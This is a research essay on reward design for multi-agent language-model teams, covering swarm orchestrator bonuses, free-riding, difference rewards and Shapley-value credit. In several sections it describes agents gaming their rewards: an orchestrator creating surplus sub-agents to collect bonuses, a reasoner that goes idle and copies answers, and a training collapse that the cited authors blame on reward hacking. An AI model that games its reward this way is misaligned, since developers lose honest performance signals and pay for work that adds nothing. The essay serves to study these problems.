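Moonshot compared how long each setup took to reach a given item-F1 on WideSearch. As the target rose from 30% to 70%, the single agent's time grew from about 1.8 to more than 7 times a reference value, while the swarm's stayed between 0.6 and 1.6 times that value. The swarm was therefore 3 to 4.5 times faster, and its advantage grew as the target rose. Kimi's launch announcement gives the same range as a reduction in critical steps and then converts it to clock time, so the measurement may be closer to a count of steps than to elapsed time. Moonshot also claims in the announcement that the swarm cut runtime by 80%, or a factor of five, in internal evaluations.

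These comparisons cover accuracy and time, not the total number of tokens. On BrowseComp, the orchestrator could take up to 15 steps and each sub-agent up to 100, so a swarm of ten could do far more work than its critical-step count reflects. The comparisons also set a swarm against a single agent, not against a swarm whose orchestrator had the same tools but no PARL training, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from the reward.

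### When an added reward is harmless

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out when an added reward leaves the best policy unchanged (a policy is a rule for choosing actions). Give every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and whenever the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, add

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the factor by which the agent discounts later rewards. Over a whole run, the discounted terms cancel in pairs. If the potential is zero at the end, what remains is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state. Every policy gains or loses the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change. The paper also proves a converse: for any added reward that does not have this form, there are environments in which it changes the best policy.

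Moonshot's creation bonus doesn't have this form, because the orchestrator keeps it. A safe version would use a potential of, say, 0.1 for each sub-agent currently at work. Without discounting, the orchestrator would gain 0.1 when it created a sub-agent and lose 0.1 when the sub-agent stopped, so creating useless sub-agents would earn it no net bonus.

The safe version, a potential-based bonus, would have no effect with Moonshot's training algorithm. The algorithm samples several attempts at the same problem, subtracts the average reward from each attempt's total, and uses the difference to adjust every step of that attempt. A potential-based bonus adds the same constant to each total, so the subtraction removes it. To break serial collapse with this algorithm, a bonus has to change which attempts score best. That makes it dangerous to keep, which is a good argument for reducing it to zero.

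Reducing the bonuses to zero corrects the objective, but the orchestrator may still delegate too much. Training gets stuck at a suboptimal behaviour in serial collapse, and it could get stuck at excessive delegation too. Without the bonuses, surplus sub-agents earn no reward, but they also add no critical steps, so training puts little pressure on the orchestrator to stop creating them.

One independent test fits this worry. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as orchestrators on 400 samples from eight tasks, with all of them drawing sub-agents from the same pool of models. K2.5 ran the most sub-agents at once on average, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved more time with slightly fewer, and Gemini 3 Flash saved the most with a moderate number. Time saving was measured as the time the same work would take serially divided by the actual time. K2.5's average accuracy was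 32.81, against 50.49 for GPT-5.4 and about 40 for three other open models. On the tasks taken from WideSearch, K2.5 scored 12.05 and GPT-5.4 scored 38.67.

I don't think this proves that the creation bonus left a lasting habit. Unlike Moonshot, Gao and colleagues barred the orchestrator from using tools and hid part of the task from it, and they used different models as sub-agents. Another open model, Qwen3.5-397B, also ran unusually many sub-agents at once. Only GPT-5.4 scored higher than K2.5 on root cause analysis and on a treasure hunt that requires sub-agents with different roles. But the test shows that an orchestrator can run many sub-agents without saving time, and that K2.5's results in Moonshot's setup may not carry over to others.

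### Paying subordinates for obedience, and training both levels

The bonus for finished subtasks resembles one that Dayan and Hinton proposed in *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (1992), except that theirs goes to the agent that does the task instead of the one that assigns it. Each manager sets tasks for the sub-managers below it and rewards them for doing as they're told. A sub-manager earns its reward even if the task didn't help the manager satisfy its own superior, and it earns nothing if it ignores the task but happens to help that superior.

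This gives each level a clear objective of its own. A sub-manager has to learn only how to carry out orders, and the manager, which is rewarded only from above, has to learn which orders are worth giving. A feudal manager also has no reason to hand out trivial tasks, because it earns nothing when a subordinate completes one. The K2.5 orchestrator does earn a reward for completed subtasks, until the weight on that reward reaches zero. However, the feudal scheme requires sub-agents that learn and a reliable way to tell whether they carried out an order. Moonshot avoids the first requirement by freezing the sub-agents.

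Other researchers do train both levels. M-GRPO (2025) extends group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm that compares several attempts at one problem with their average, by making this comparison separately for the main agent and the sub-agents. It reports better results on three research benchmarks than the same kind of training with frozen sub-agents, which is direct evidence that freezing can reduce performance. In WideSeek-R1 (2026), a single model acts as both the lead agent and the parallel sub-agents, each with its own context, and training improves it in both roles together.

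Neither result shows that Moonshot made the wrong choice at its own scale. According to Zhang, most academic methods train small or moderate teams on runs of 10 to 100 steps, while K2.5's swarm can take 1,500. One final score has to cover all of those steps, and the longer the run, the harder it is to judge any single decision from that score. Training both levels on a shared score could also teach a sub-agent to free-ride, contributing little while still receiving the full reward. Freezing the sub-agents prevents them from learning this, though they may still contribute little.

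### Later rewards that include cost

Two later orchestrators treat secondary goals differently from K2.5. Both keep the agents below the orchestrator fixed, and both include a reward for economy.

In *Small Model as Master Orchestrator*, Yuan, Xiong and colleagues (2026) trained ParaManager from a model with 4 billion parameters. Its reward combines answer correctness, correct formatting, diversity and efficiency. Half of the diversity reward depends on making at least 1.25 calls per round on average, and the other half on using at least three different tools. Exceeding these thresholds earns nothing extra, which limits spurious parallelism without any schedule. The efficiency reward falls once a run exceeds 12,288 tokens or 8 units of tool cost, and reaches zero at double those amounts.

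The thresholds create a smaller version of the same problem. The published formula adds the four parts without weights, so meeting both diversity thresholds is worth 1 point, as much as a correct answer. On an easy question, the orchestrator can gain by making calls it doesn't need, as long as it stays within budget. Yuan and colleagues describe no reduction of this reward during training. They found that tool use was much more evenly distributed after training and interpret this as matching tools to each subtask. That may be right, but the orchestrator also earned points for variety, so the change is weak evidence for it.

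Yuan and colleagues also saw something very close to serial collapse. When they started reinforcement learning directly from the base model, the orchestrator stopped using tools and answered in a single turn. They attribute this to malformed calls, which caused most early attempts to fail. They solved the problem by first training the model on 4,470 examples of successful orchestration, including some in which it recovers from errors. The diversity reward seems to have been active in the failed run. If it was, a bonus for parallel calls isn't enough when the model can't yet make a valid call.

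Yuan and colleagues also compared ParaManager with a version limited to one call at a time. On mathematics problems, ParaManager reached 82.3% accuracy with about 55,000 tokens in 529 seconds, while the limited version reached 76.5% with about 47,000 tokens in 660 seconds. Working in parallel therefore took 20% less time but used 18% more tokens. They attribute the higher accuracy to cross-checking between independent attempts. A measure like critical steps would reflect the saved time but not the extra tokens.

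*E³-ORCH* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) drops the parallelism bonus. Its orchestrator sets an intermediate goal, then writes a plan that lists the subtasks and the dependencies between them. Software runs each subtask as soon as its inputs are ready, so independent subtasks run in parallel automatically. Between 16.7% and 40.4% of calls ran in parallel, depending on the benchmark, compared with none in the systems it was tested against. The bonus is apparently unnecessary when the orchestrator has to state the dependencies.

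E³-ORCH has separate rewards for performance, cost and completeness. To score cost, Liu and colleagues generate several alternative decisions from the same point in a run and compare what happens afterwards:

$$R_{\text{cost}}(\nu) = \frac{\text{average cost of the alternatives} - C(\nu)}{\text{standard deviation of those costs} + \delta},$$

where $C(\nu)$ is the cost of everything that follows decision $\nu$ and $\delta$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A decision scores above zero if it leads to a cheaper run than the average alternative. Twelve sub-agents doing the work of four would score badly here, although their critical steps would look fine.

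Completeness is a simpler check than Moonshot's finishing bonus. A decision scores 1 if it is well formed and the system can execute it, and 0 otherwise. The orchestrator can't raise this score by adding easy subtasks, because one valid plan already earns the maximum.

Unlike Moonshot, Liu and colleagues tested the effect of removing individual parts of their method. Removing the cost reward lowered performance by only 0.7 to 1.7 points but raised token cost by 24% to 82%. Accuracy figures alone would barely reveal this change, which is a reason to want token totals for K2.5's swarm. The orchestrator trained with the cost reward did not always shift towards the cheaper agent. Over training, the weaker and cheaper of two agents went from 59% to 75% of calls on a set of mathematics problems, but from 55% to 32% on a set of simulated household tasks.

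Performance also depends on how the rewards are combined. E³-ORCH puts each reward on a common scale before adding them up. When Liu and colleagues added the raw rewards first, as Moonshot's formula does, performance fell by 1.3 to 2.0 points. Very different behaviour can produce similar totals. In the invented table above, the totals for a good division of the task and a pile of trivial subtasks differ by only 0.03. Liu and colleagues' experiments used an orchestrator with 7 billion parameters and ordinary benchmarks, so we can't tell from them how large the effect would be in a swarm of 100.

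The bonus for creating subagents can be phased out once the orchestrator has learned to delegate, because nobody wants parallelism for its own sake. But owners still want lower costs, and if the cost term went to zero, the orchestrator would have no incentive to limit the work they pay for. I therefore expect a good design to phase out the bonus, as Moonshot does, and keep a penalty for total work throughout training, as Liu and colleagues appear to do.

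With K2.6, Moonshot expanded the swarm to as many as 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps, according to Kimi's announcement. The basic method seems to have stayed the same, since Kimi's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* also attributes the newer swarm to PARL. Zhang treats the K2.6 material as evidence of deployment scale, not as a reproducible training recipe. For the next model, Kimi K3, Moonshot reports a BrowseComp score of 91.2%, according to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. The higher score doesn't show whether the orchestrator's reward changed or whether it now accounts for the resources the sub-agents use.

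## Teams trained on one shared reward, and the agent that stops contributing

Moonshot kept its sub-agents from learning to work against each other by not training them. Developers who want to train every agent can use another simple remedy, a shared reward. Each agent then receives the team's whole result as its score, so $u_i = W$ for every agent $i$.

The argument for this is strong. An agent can raise its score only by raising the system objective, so it can't gain at the team's expense. The best joint choice is also always an equilibrium, because no change by one agent could improve on it. Suppose the helpdesk owner scores both agents on the number of tickets solved. The triage agent then gathers details, which leads to 90 solved tickets instead of 70 or 54, and the solver has nothing to gain from rejections. (If the owner also cares about triage time, it has to go into the shared score.)

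A shared reward doesn't rule out bad equilibria. Suppose a planning agent writes full solutions because its partner contributes nothing, and the partner contributes nothing because it already has a full solution. If those solutions leave nothing useful to add, neither agent can raise the score by changing its own behavior alone, even if dividing the work would score higher.

### A reasoner that copies the planner

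*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports something much like this in ReMA, an existing system in which two agents solve mathematics problems together. A planner breaks the problem down, sets intermediate goals and monitors progress, while a reasoner does the step-by-step work. They take turns until the planner signals the end and the reasoner states the answer. Both agents run on the same weights and differ only in their system prompts. Training scores the final answer and assigns that score to every turn of both agents.

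One of their examples is to count the ways to arrange the letters of "ELLIPSE". The trained planner did the whole calculation in its first turn, overlooked the second E and got 2,520. The reasoner returned a blank response. The planner then signalled the end, and the reasoner copied out 2,520. With the remedy described below, the planner asked which letters repeat, the reasoner found both pairs, and the team got the correct answer of 1,260.

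Zhang and colleagues measured an agent's contribution by blocking the model's attention to everything the agent had written in one step, then checking how much the predictions for the next step changed. If they barely changed, the step had little influence. This is a reasonable way to detect idleness, but it doesn't measure usefulness, since a misleading step can also change the next one a great deal.

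In the untrained model, both agents had substantial influence. After ReMA training, the reasoner had much less influence than the planner, and accuracy on MATH500's 500 problems went from 75.0% to 74.4%. A prompt that forbade blank or trivial replies and told the planner to leave the final calculation to the reasoner narrowed the gap in influence and brought accuracy to 75.6%. These accuracy differences amount to only a few problems, so the evidence for idleness is the influence measure. In a longer training run with the 7-billion-parameter model, the reasoner's influence rose slightly and then fell towards zero, while the planner's grew. After about 150 steps, the training reward collapsed to zero.

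### Why people shirk in teams

Economists have a standard explanation for idleness in teams. *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) studies workers who share what they jointly produce. Suppose each of two workers can make an effort that adds 10 to the team's income and costs that worker 6, for a net gain of 4. If the workers split the income equally, the one who makes the effort gets back only 5 and loses 1. Each is better off idle whatever the other does, so both end up with 0, although each would get 4 if both worked.

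Changing the split doesn't help. Border, in *Moral hazard in teams* (lecture notes on the same model), writes the constraint as

$$\sum_i s_i(x) = x \quad \text{for every income } x,$$

where $s_i(x)$ is worker $i$'s pay. For both to work, each must earn at least 6 more when income is 20 than when it is 10. That takes 12, and income is only 10 higher.

Holmstrom's solution is a principal who runs a pay scheme that does not balance the budget. In the example, the principal could pay each worker 10 if income reaches 20, and otherwise keep all the income. A worker who idles while the other works now loses 10 to save 6. Joint idleness remains an equilibrium, however, because working alone earns nothing. Rasmusen (1987) points out in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams* that such contracts induce the best effort levels from risk-neutral workers, but not generally from risk-averse ones.

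The ReMA reasoner receives the full reward rather than a share of it, so it isn't free-riding in this sense. Training can copy a reward and give each agent the full 10, which a partnership can't do with money. An agent that gets the full 10 would still work if its effort carried a penalty of 6. A model also has no penalty for effort unless the developer adds one, such as a deduction for each token. Without such a penalty, even halving the reward would make no difference under GRPO, because the algorithm divides rewards by their spread. ReMA's two agents also share their weights, so there is no separate reasoner that could benefit from the planner's work.

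Idleness under a shared reward must therefore have another cause. It could be a penalty on length or effort that exceeds what an agent's work adds to its score. ReMA has no such penalty, because its reward depends only on the final answer, so two possible causes remain. Credit may be too noisy, since a blank turn in a successful attempt gets the same reward as the turn that solved the problem. Or the training loss, the formula that turns rewards into changes to the weights, may favour idle attempts.

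### Dividing by the number of turns

Zhang and colleagues blame the loss. In ReMA, attempt $i$ enters the objective as the average over its turns,

$$\bar{L}_i = \frac{L_{i,1} + L_{i,2} + \dots + L_{i,T_i}}{T_i},$$

where $T_i$ is the number of turns and $L_{i,t}$ is the contribution of turn $t$. The objective is then the average of $\bar{L}_i$ over all attempts at the problem. Dividing by $T_i$ stops long conversations from dominating the update. But it also means that each turn counts for 1/2 in a two-turn success and only 1/6 in a six-turn success. Other things equal, training reinforces the opening of the short conversation three times as strongly. In the first 20 training steps, conversations with blank or copied replies did have fewer turns than the others.

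This explanation is incomplete. Dividing by 2 instead of 6 triples the penalty for failure as well as the reinforcement for success, so the formula penalizes a short failed attempt more than a long one, the opposite of what Zhang and colleagues claim. GRPO measures each reward against the group average, so if short and long conversations succeeded equally often, the larger reinforcements and penalties would cancel out on average. The division speeds up a drift towards idleness only if short conversations succeed more often than average. That's plausible early in training, when a weak model can easily make mistakes over several turns, but Zhang and colleagues show only that idle conversations are shorter.

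Their remedy has three parts. First, they remove the division by $T_i$. Second, they add a small bonus for influence, which they measure as the change in the probability of the next step when the model can't see the current one. They average this change over similar steps from different attempts, loosely following the Shapley value, which averages an agent's contribution over all orders of assembling a team. (The printed formula subtracts in an order that would give influential steps a low score, presumably by mistake.) Third, they let the reasoner discard its earlier work and start again. The reasoner earns a bonus if hiding that work makes a correct final answer more probable or a wrong one less probable, and a penalty in the opposite cases.

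The table gives average accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks for three sizes of Qwen2.5 models.

| Parameters | Two agents, prompted only | Two agents, ReMA training | One agent, trained | Two agents, with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 30.6 | 42.6 | 45.7 | 48.1 |
| 7 billion | 50.2 | 52.0 | 55.1 | 58.4 |
| 14 billion | 55.4 | 57.2 | 58.1 | 62.5 |

ReMA training beats prompting alone at every size, so a team can improve on average while one agent stops contributing. An owner who looked only at the rising score would not notice that the agent had stopped. Comparing ReMA with a single trained agent is more informative, because the single agent does better every time, and the owner would do better to drop one of the agents.

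With the remedy, the pair beats the single agent by 2.4 to 4.4 points, and both agents become more influential during training. Part of this gain may come from extra training data. Base models rarely restart on their own, so Zhang and colleagues first trained their models on conversations into which GPT-4o had inserted faulty reasoning followed by a restart.

They also removed each part of the remedy, one at a time. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, the full method scored 52.3. Restoring the division by the number of turns lowered the score to 47.9, removing the influence bonus lowered it to 45.3, and removing the restart bonus lowered it to 50.6. The influence bonus therefore matters at least as much as the division, which suggests that noisy credit is a large part of the problem. But the influence bonus is a local utility, and adding it weakens the protection that a shared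 reward provides. A reasoner could in principle earn the bonus by confusing the planner. The bonus had a tenth of the weight of the final result, and at that weight it apparently did little harm.

Zhang and colleagues tried one other fix, having a separate model judge each turn. Training collapsed after 30 steps, which they attribute to reward hacking. But their published formula adds the judge's score to the probability ratio that the algorithm uses to limit updates, not to the reward. That alone could cause a collapse, so the failure is weak evidence against scoring individual turns.

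### Why long runs make credit harder

ReMA's conversations are short. Credit assignment gets noisier in runs as long as those of K2.5's swarm, because the effect of each decision on the final score is mixed with the effects of all the others. Zhang argues this informally and gives no exact rate, because that depends on the noise in the task.

Suppose the final score is the sum of $T$ independent decisions that matter equally. The correlation between any one decision and the score is $1/\sqrt{T}$, which is 0.32 for 10 decisions, 0.10 for 100 and 0.026 for 1,500. The number of runs needed to detect one decision's effect grows roughly in proportion to $T$, so training on 1,500 decisions would take about 150 times as many runs as training on 10, and each run would be 150 times as long. Real runs are less uniform, and a decision that ruins the whole job, such as deleting the only copy of a file,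 is easy to detect in a run of any length.

More runs don't automatically solve the problem either. If an orchestrator creates a sub-agent, that run doesn't show what would have happened from the same point without it. Comparing runs with the sub-agent to runs without it also picks up any differences that existed before it was created. Developers can instead reward intermediate steps, and Zhang notes that this leaves less work for credit assignment. But agents can game those rewards, including K2.5's bonus for finished subtasks.

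### One score, different baselines

A shared reward can also make training unstable, even when runs are short. *Dr. MAS* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studies a team that answers questions in at most four turns. A verifier calls a search agent if the team needs more information and an answer agent if it has enough. All three agents receive the same score, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, apart from a small penalty for invalid actions.

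GRPO turns each reward $R$ into an advantage, $(R-\mu)/\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation over all attempts at the same question. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. However, agents act more often in some attempts than in others. If four of five attempts succeed, $\mu$ is 0.8 and $\sigma$ is 0.4, so each success has an advantage of +0.5 and the failure has −2. If the search agent acts once in one of the successful attempts and three times in the failed one, its advantages are +0.5, −2, −2 and −2. The advantages of the five attempts average zero, but the search agent's average about −1.4 and are unusually large in magnitude.

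Feng and colleagues show that using the group's statistics multiplies the average squared size of agent $k$'s update by about

$$\frac{\sigma_k^2 + (\mu_k-\mu)^2}{\sigma^2},$$

where $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and standard deviation over only the steps in which that agent acts. (They leave out a correction term that they found to be small.) In the example, the factor is about 3. Their fix is to use $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ for each agent. The search agent's advantages then become +1.73 for the step in the successful attempt and −0.58 for each of the others. They average zero, and the factor is 1.

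The table gives average accuracy over seven question-answering benchmarks, with 16 attempts per question. In some teams, the three agents share one set of weights, and in others each has its own.

| Model and weights | One agent, trained | Team, group statistics | Team, per-agent statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion, shared | 32.5 | 34.8 | 36.7 |
| 3 billion, separate | 32.5 | 34.5 | 36.9 |
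| 7 billion, shared | 42.1 | 41.5 | 42.5 |
| 7 billion, separate | 42.1 | 28.0 | 43.8 |

In the run that scored 28.0, the team learned never to call the search agent. The result resembles the idle reasoner, but the cause here was that the search agent's updates grew so large that the calculation stopped producing valid numbers. The verifier decides when to search, so it probably learned not to call an agent that training had already broken. That would be a sensible response, but anyone who looked only at the verifier's decisions would miss the fault.

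Feng and colleagues report a relative gain of 15.2% on search across all four settings. Without the collapsed run, the gain is about 5%, or 1.8 points. On mathematics, where a solver and a verifier work together, it is 5.6%, or 3.2 points. Per-agent normalization therefore seems to improve results modestly in most settings and to prevent an occasional collapse. In the setting that collapsed, adjusting only the mean for each agent raised accuracy from 28.0 to 39.1, and adjusting only the standard deviation raised it to 42.9, so most of the damage came from updates of the wrong size.

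The fix doesn't identify which agent did the work, and Feng and colleagues list credit assignment as unsolved. Every turn an agent takes in a successful attempt, even a blank one, still gets the same advantage. In ReMA, the planner and the reasoner each act once per round, so their statistics would be identical, and normalizing them separately wouldn't distinguish the agent that solved the problem from the one that copied the answer.

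## Paying each agent for the difference it makes

A shared reward gives the same score to the agent that solved a problem and the agent that copied the answer. Developers can instead score each agent on how much worse the team would have done without its contribution. This idea is older than language models. In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, Wolpert and Tumer (1999) considered large groups of simple learning programs with little or no central control. They asked which private utility each learner should have so that the group achieves a high "world utility", a rating of the whole system.

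They point out that a government has to steer people who already have their own goals, whereas the designer of such a system can choose the agents' goals. The designer therefore doesn't need auctions or other mechanisms to make the agents answer honestly. The same is true when a company trains all its own agents, but not when agents work for different owners.

### The difference reward

Give each agent $i$ a fixed default action $d_i$. Its difference reward is the system objective as achieved, minus what it would have been if the agent had taken its default action and everyone else had acted the same:

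$$D_i(a) = W(a_i, a_{-i}) - W(d_i, a_{-i}).$$

The agent's own choice $a_i$ appears only in the first term. If it switches to $a_i'$, the second term cancels, so

$$D_i(a_i', a_{-i}) - D_i(a_i, a_{-i}) = W(a_i', a_{-i}) - W(a_i, a_{-i}).$$

When an agent changes its action, its reward changes by exactly as much as the system objective does. Wolpert and Tumer call a private utility "factored" if the whole system benefits whenever that utility rises. Their best-known version sets the agent's action to zero, roughly as if the agent had never existed, which is why they named it the wonderful life utility.

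In the helpdesk example, suppose the triage agent's default is to forward tickets at once and the solver's is to reject vague tickets, as the original metrics encouraged.

| Agent and action | What the other agent does | Tickets solved | Solved with the default | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage agent gathers details | Accepts all | 90 | 70 | 20 |
| Triage agent gathers details | Rejects vague tickets | 90 | 54 | 36 |
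| Solver accepts all | Forwards at once | 70 | 54 | 16 |
| Solver accepts all | Gathers details | 90 | 90 | 0 |

The default actions always earn 0, so the triage agent does better by gathering details whatever the solver does. The solver does better by accepting vague tickets as long as there are any, but careful triage leaves none, and then the solver's choice makes no difference. The helpdesk ends up solving 90 tickets instead of 54. If $W$ also subtracts one ticket for every 50 minutes of triage time, the extra 400 minutes lower it by 8 tickets, and careful triage still earns 12 or 28, depending on the solver's choice.

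Game theorists call this a potential game, meaning that when one agent alone changes its action, a single function, here $W$, changes by the same amount as that agent's score. If the agents take turns making changes that raise their own scores, $W$ rises every time, whereas under the original metrics each selfish change lowered it. Because the number of choices is finite, the agents must eventually stop at an equilibrium.

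The agents can still reach a poor equilibrium, as they can under a shared reward. Suppose a planner and a reasoner have 100 problems to solve. If the planner writes brief plans, they solve all 100 when the reasoner works and none when it's idle. If the planner writes full solutions, they solve 80 either way. When the planner writes full solutions and the reasoner is idle, they are stuck at 80, because neither can raise the total by changing only its own action. *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* calls such a point an "on-axis" maximum of the world utility.

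### Detecting one's own effect

The difference reward's advantage over a shared reward is that an agent can learn from it more easily. The two have the same equilibria, good and bad, because they differ only by a term that the agent can't influence.

Wolpert and Tumer call this second requirement learnability. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* explains it as a signal-to-noise ratio, which is high if an agent's score depends mostly on its own actions and low if it depends mostly on everyone else's. Suppose a company runs 50 helpdesks and scores every agent on the total number of tickets solved. If each helpdesk's daily total varies independently with a standard deviation of 5 tickets, the company's total has a standard deviation of about 35. If a triage agent adds 20 tickets a day by starting to gather details, detecting the effect at two standard errors would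 take about 25 days with the new behaviour and 25 without it. Under the difference reward, one day of each is enough, because the other 49 helpdesks add the same amount to both terms and so cancel out.

This cancellation can also reduce the information that agents need. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011) points out that a shared reward in a large network requires every router to receive the entire network's throughput at each step. With a difference reward, the parts of the network that a router doesn't affect cancel out.

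Wolpert and Tumer report successes with this approach in packet routing and in variants of the El Farol bar problem, in which people want to visit a bar only if it isn't too crowded. Suppose ten agents choose between going and staying home, and each visitor's enjoyment is 10 minus the number of visitors. If each agent cares only about its own enjoyment, nine will go, because the ninth still gets 1, and total enjoyment will be 9. With a difference reward and a default of staying home, the fifth visitor earns 1 for raising the total from 24 to 25, while a sixth would earn −1 for lowering it to 24. Five agents therefore go, and total enjoyment is 25. The original learners were far simpler than language models. Recalculating $W$ for a different action takes little compute in an artificial problem like this one, but for a team of language models it usually means running part of the job again.

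### The Shapley value

Difference rewards don't add up to the team's result. When the triage agent gathers details and the solver accepts everything, the triage agent earns 20 and the solver earns 0, although the helpdesk solves 36 more tickets than it would if both used their defaults. This is harmless in training, where rewards don't come out of a fixed total, but it matters when agents have to divide a fixed sum, such as a fee.

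The Shapley value divides the whole sum. To calculate it, add the agents to the team one at a time, record how much each adds on joining, and average over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

where $N$ is the set of all $n$ agents and $v(S)$ is what a team made up only of the agents in $S$ would achieve. With two agents there are only two orders, so

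$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\, v(\{1\}) + \tfrac12\,\bigl[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\})\bigr].$$

*Shapley-Coop* (Hua, Chen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two agents in a locked room. One can pull a lever at a cost of 1, which lets the other leave through a door and gain 10. Together they gain 9, and neither gains anything alone, so each has a Shapley value of 4.5. The agent at the door should therefore pay the other 5.5. Without the payment, neither has a reason to pull the lever.

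In the helpdesk example, an agent counts as absent when it takes its default action. Careful triage alone adds 36 tickets, a solver that accepts everything adds 16 alone, and the two together add 36. The triage agent therefore adds 36 tickets without the solver and 20 with it, and its value is the average, 28. The solver adds 16 without careful triage and none with it, so its value is 8. All of the solver's credit comes from a situation that careful triage prevents.

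The Shapley value may divide the reward fairly, but it doesn't necessarily create a good incentive. In the planner and reasoner example, suppose the reasoner is ready to work but can't solve anything without input from the planner. Brief plans solve no problems without the reasoner and 100 with it, so the planner's Shapley value is 50. Full solutions solve 80 problems with or without the reasoner, so its Shapley value is 80. A planner rewarded with its Shapley value will therefore write full solutions, and the team will solve 80 problems instead of 100. The difference reward would give the planner 100 for brief plans and 80 for full solutions. The Shapley value fails here because half of it depends on how the planner would do without the reasoner, even though the reasoner is available.

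Shapley values can also reward duplicated work. If two agents independently solve the same problem, each gets half the credit, because each is the first to solve it in half of the orders. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) proposes training language-model teams on Shapley values and argues that duplicating another agent's work earns almost nothing. That is true of an agent that copies, because it would have nothing to copy on its own. The paper includes no experiments.

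An exact calculation also needs a value for every possible team. That means 8 teams for three agents, but 1,024 for ten.

### Removing one worker at a time

Most methods that people have actually run are therefore closer to the difference reward, whatever their names suggest. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) introduces SHARP, in which a planner hands subtasks to workers that can search the web or run code. All of them use the same model with different prompts. After a run, SHARP masks one worker's output, has the planner answer without it and compares the results:

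$$\text{credit}_m = R(\tau) - R(\tau^{\setminus m}),$$

where $R$ is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, $\tau$ is the original run and $\tau^{\setminus m}$ is the run with worker $m$ masked. The "Shap" in the name stands for Shapley, but this is a difference reward whose default is a masked reply. If two workers find the same fact independently, masking either one changes nothing and both get 0, whereas the Shapley value would give each of them a half.

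A worker's reward is 0.9 times the shared result, plus 0.9 times its credit, plus 0.1 times a score for valid tool calls. In a successful run, a worker the team needed gets 1.8 before the tool score, and a worker that made no difference gets 0.9. Apart from the tool score, this reward aligns each worker's interests with the team's, because a worker can't influence the team's result when its output is masked.

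The planner can affect its own bonus through how it divides the job, because the division affects how well the team does without each worker. The bonus is proportional to the average of the workers' credits, with negative credits counted as zero. The planner gets the full bonus if it gives a question to one worker with no fallback and the answer is right, but it gets none if it gives the question to two workers that check each other, although that may be the safer plan. The paper doesn't test whether planners learn to avoid such backups.

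All the results in the table come from Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Each is an average over four benchmarks of multi-step questions, most of which require web search.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Planner and workers, untrained | 26.34 |
| Single agent, trained | 27.89 |
| Planner and workers, shared reward (MATPO) | 30.81 |
| SHARP | 32.56 |

*Who Deserves the Reward?* reports gains of 23.66% over single-agent methods and 14.05% over multi-agent ones. These are relative gains over the average baseline, and both averages include untrained systems. The comparison with MATPO is more informative because MATPO has the same structure as SHARP, the paper's method, but without the individual credit. SHARP's gain over MATPO is 1.75 points. On MuSiQue, the benchmark that supplied the training questions, SHARP scored 50.76 and MATPO scored 47.00. That test has only 200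 questions, so the gap is seven or eight questions. SHARP's score fell to 48.00 when only the workers received individual credit and to 47.60 when only the planner did.

The extra runs nearly doubled the time per training batch, from 684 to 1,345 seconds, but the trained team used about 8,300 tokens per question instead of 9,100. Over a great many questions, those savings might make up for the longer training.

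Masking can also measure how often worker calls affect whether the answer is correct. After training with SHARP, 13.0% of calls turned a wrong answer into a right one and 4.4% turned a right answer into a wrong one, so roughly 83% made no difference to correctness. Some of those calls were presumably useless, while others may have duplicated useful work. Masking one worker at a time can't distinguish between the two.

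In one of the harmful calls, the question was which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781. The worker reported that the governor was Thomas Jefferson and that formal parties did not yet exist, and the team answered accordingly. With the worker masked, the planner answered "Democratic-Republican", which the benchmark accepted. The worker was right about the history, but a difference reward would have given it negative credit. Such a reward aligns agents with the system objective as the developer measures it, including any mistakes in the measurement.

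Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, also assign credit by removing an agent, in a pair where one agent thinks and the other solves. They report that this often improves the pair's mathematical reasoning, but that the gains vary across models and datasets. These results and SHARP's modest margin over MATPO suggest that the benefit is real, but that developers shouldn't expect it everywhere.

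### Letting agents negotiate their shares

Shapley-Coop uses Shapley values without any training. Its self-interested agents negotiate payments among themselves. Before acting, each agent considers whether its planned action would help or harm the others, and asks for or offers compensation. Afterwards, each agent estimates its own Shapley value from the record of the task, and the agents bargain over the final shares.

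Hua and colleagues tested this in a game where four heroes have ten turns to defeat a boss. Attacking earns a hero 2 points, while healing a teammate or drawing the boss's attacks earns only 0.5, so every hero would rather attack. With ordinary negotiation, the agents rarely drew the boss's attacks, and more of them needed healing. Their total damage fell short of the boss's health in all nine games that the paper appears to list. With Shapley-Coop, they shared the protective role and did enough damage in eight of nine games. The final shares were within 3 percentage points of the paper's benchmark, but were off by up to 6.3 points when agents reasoned about payments only beforehand.

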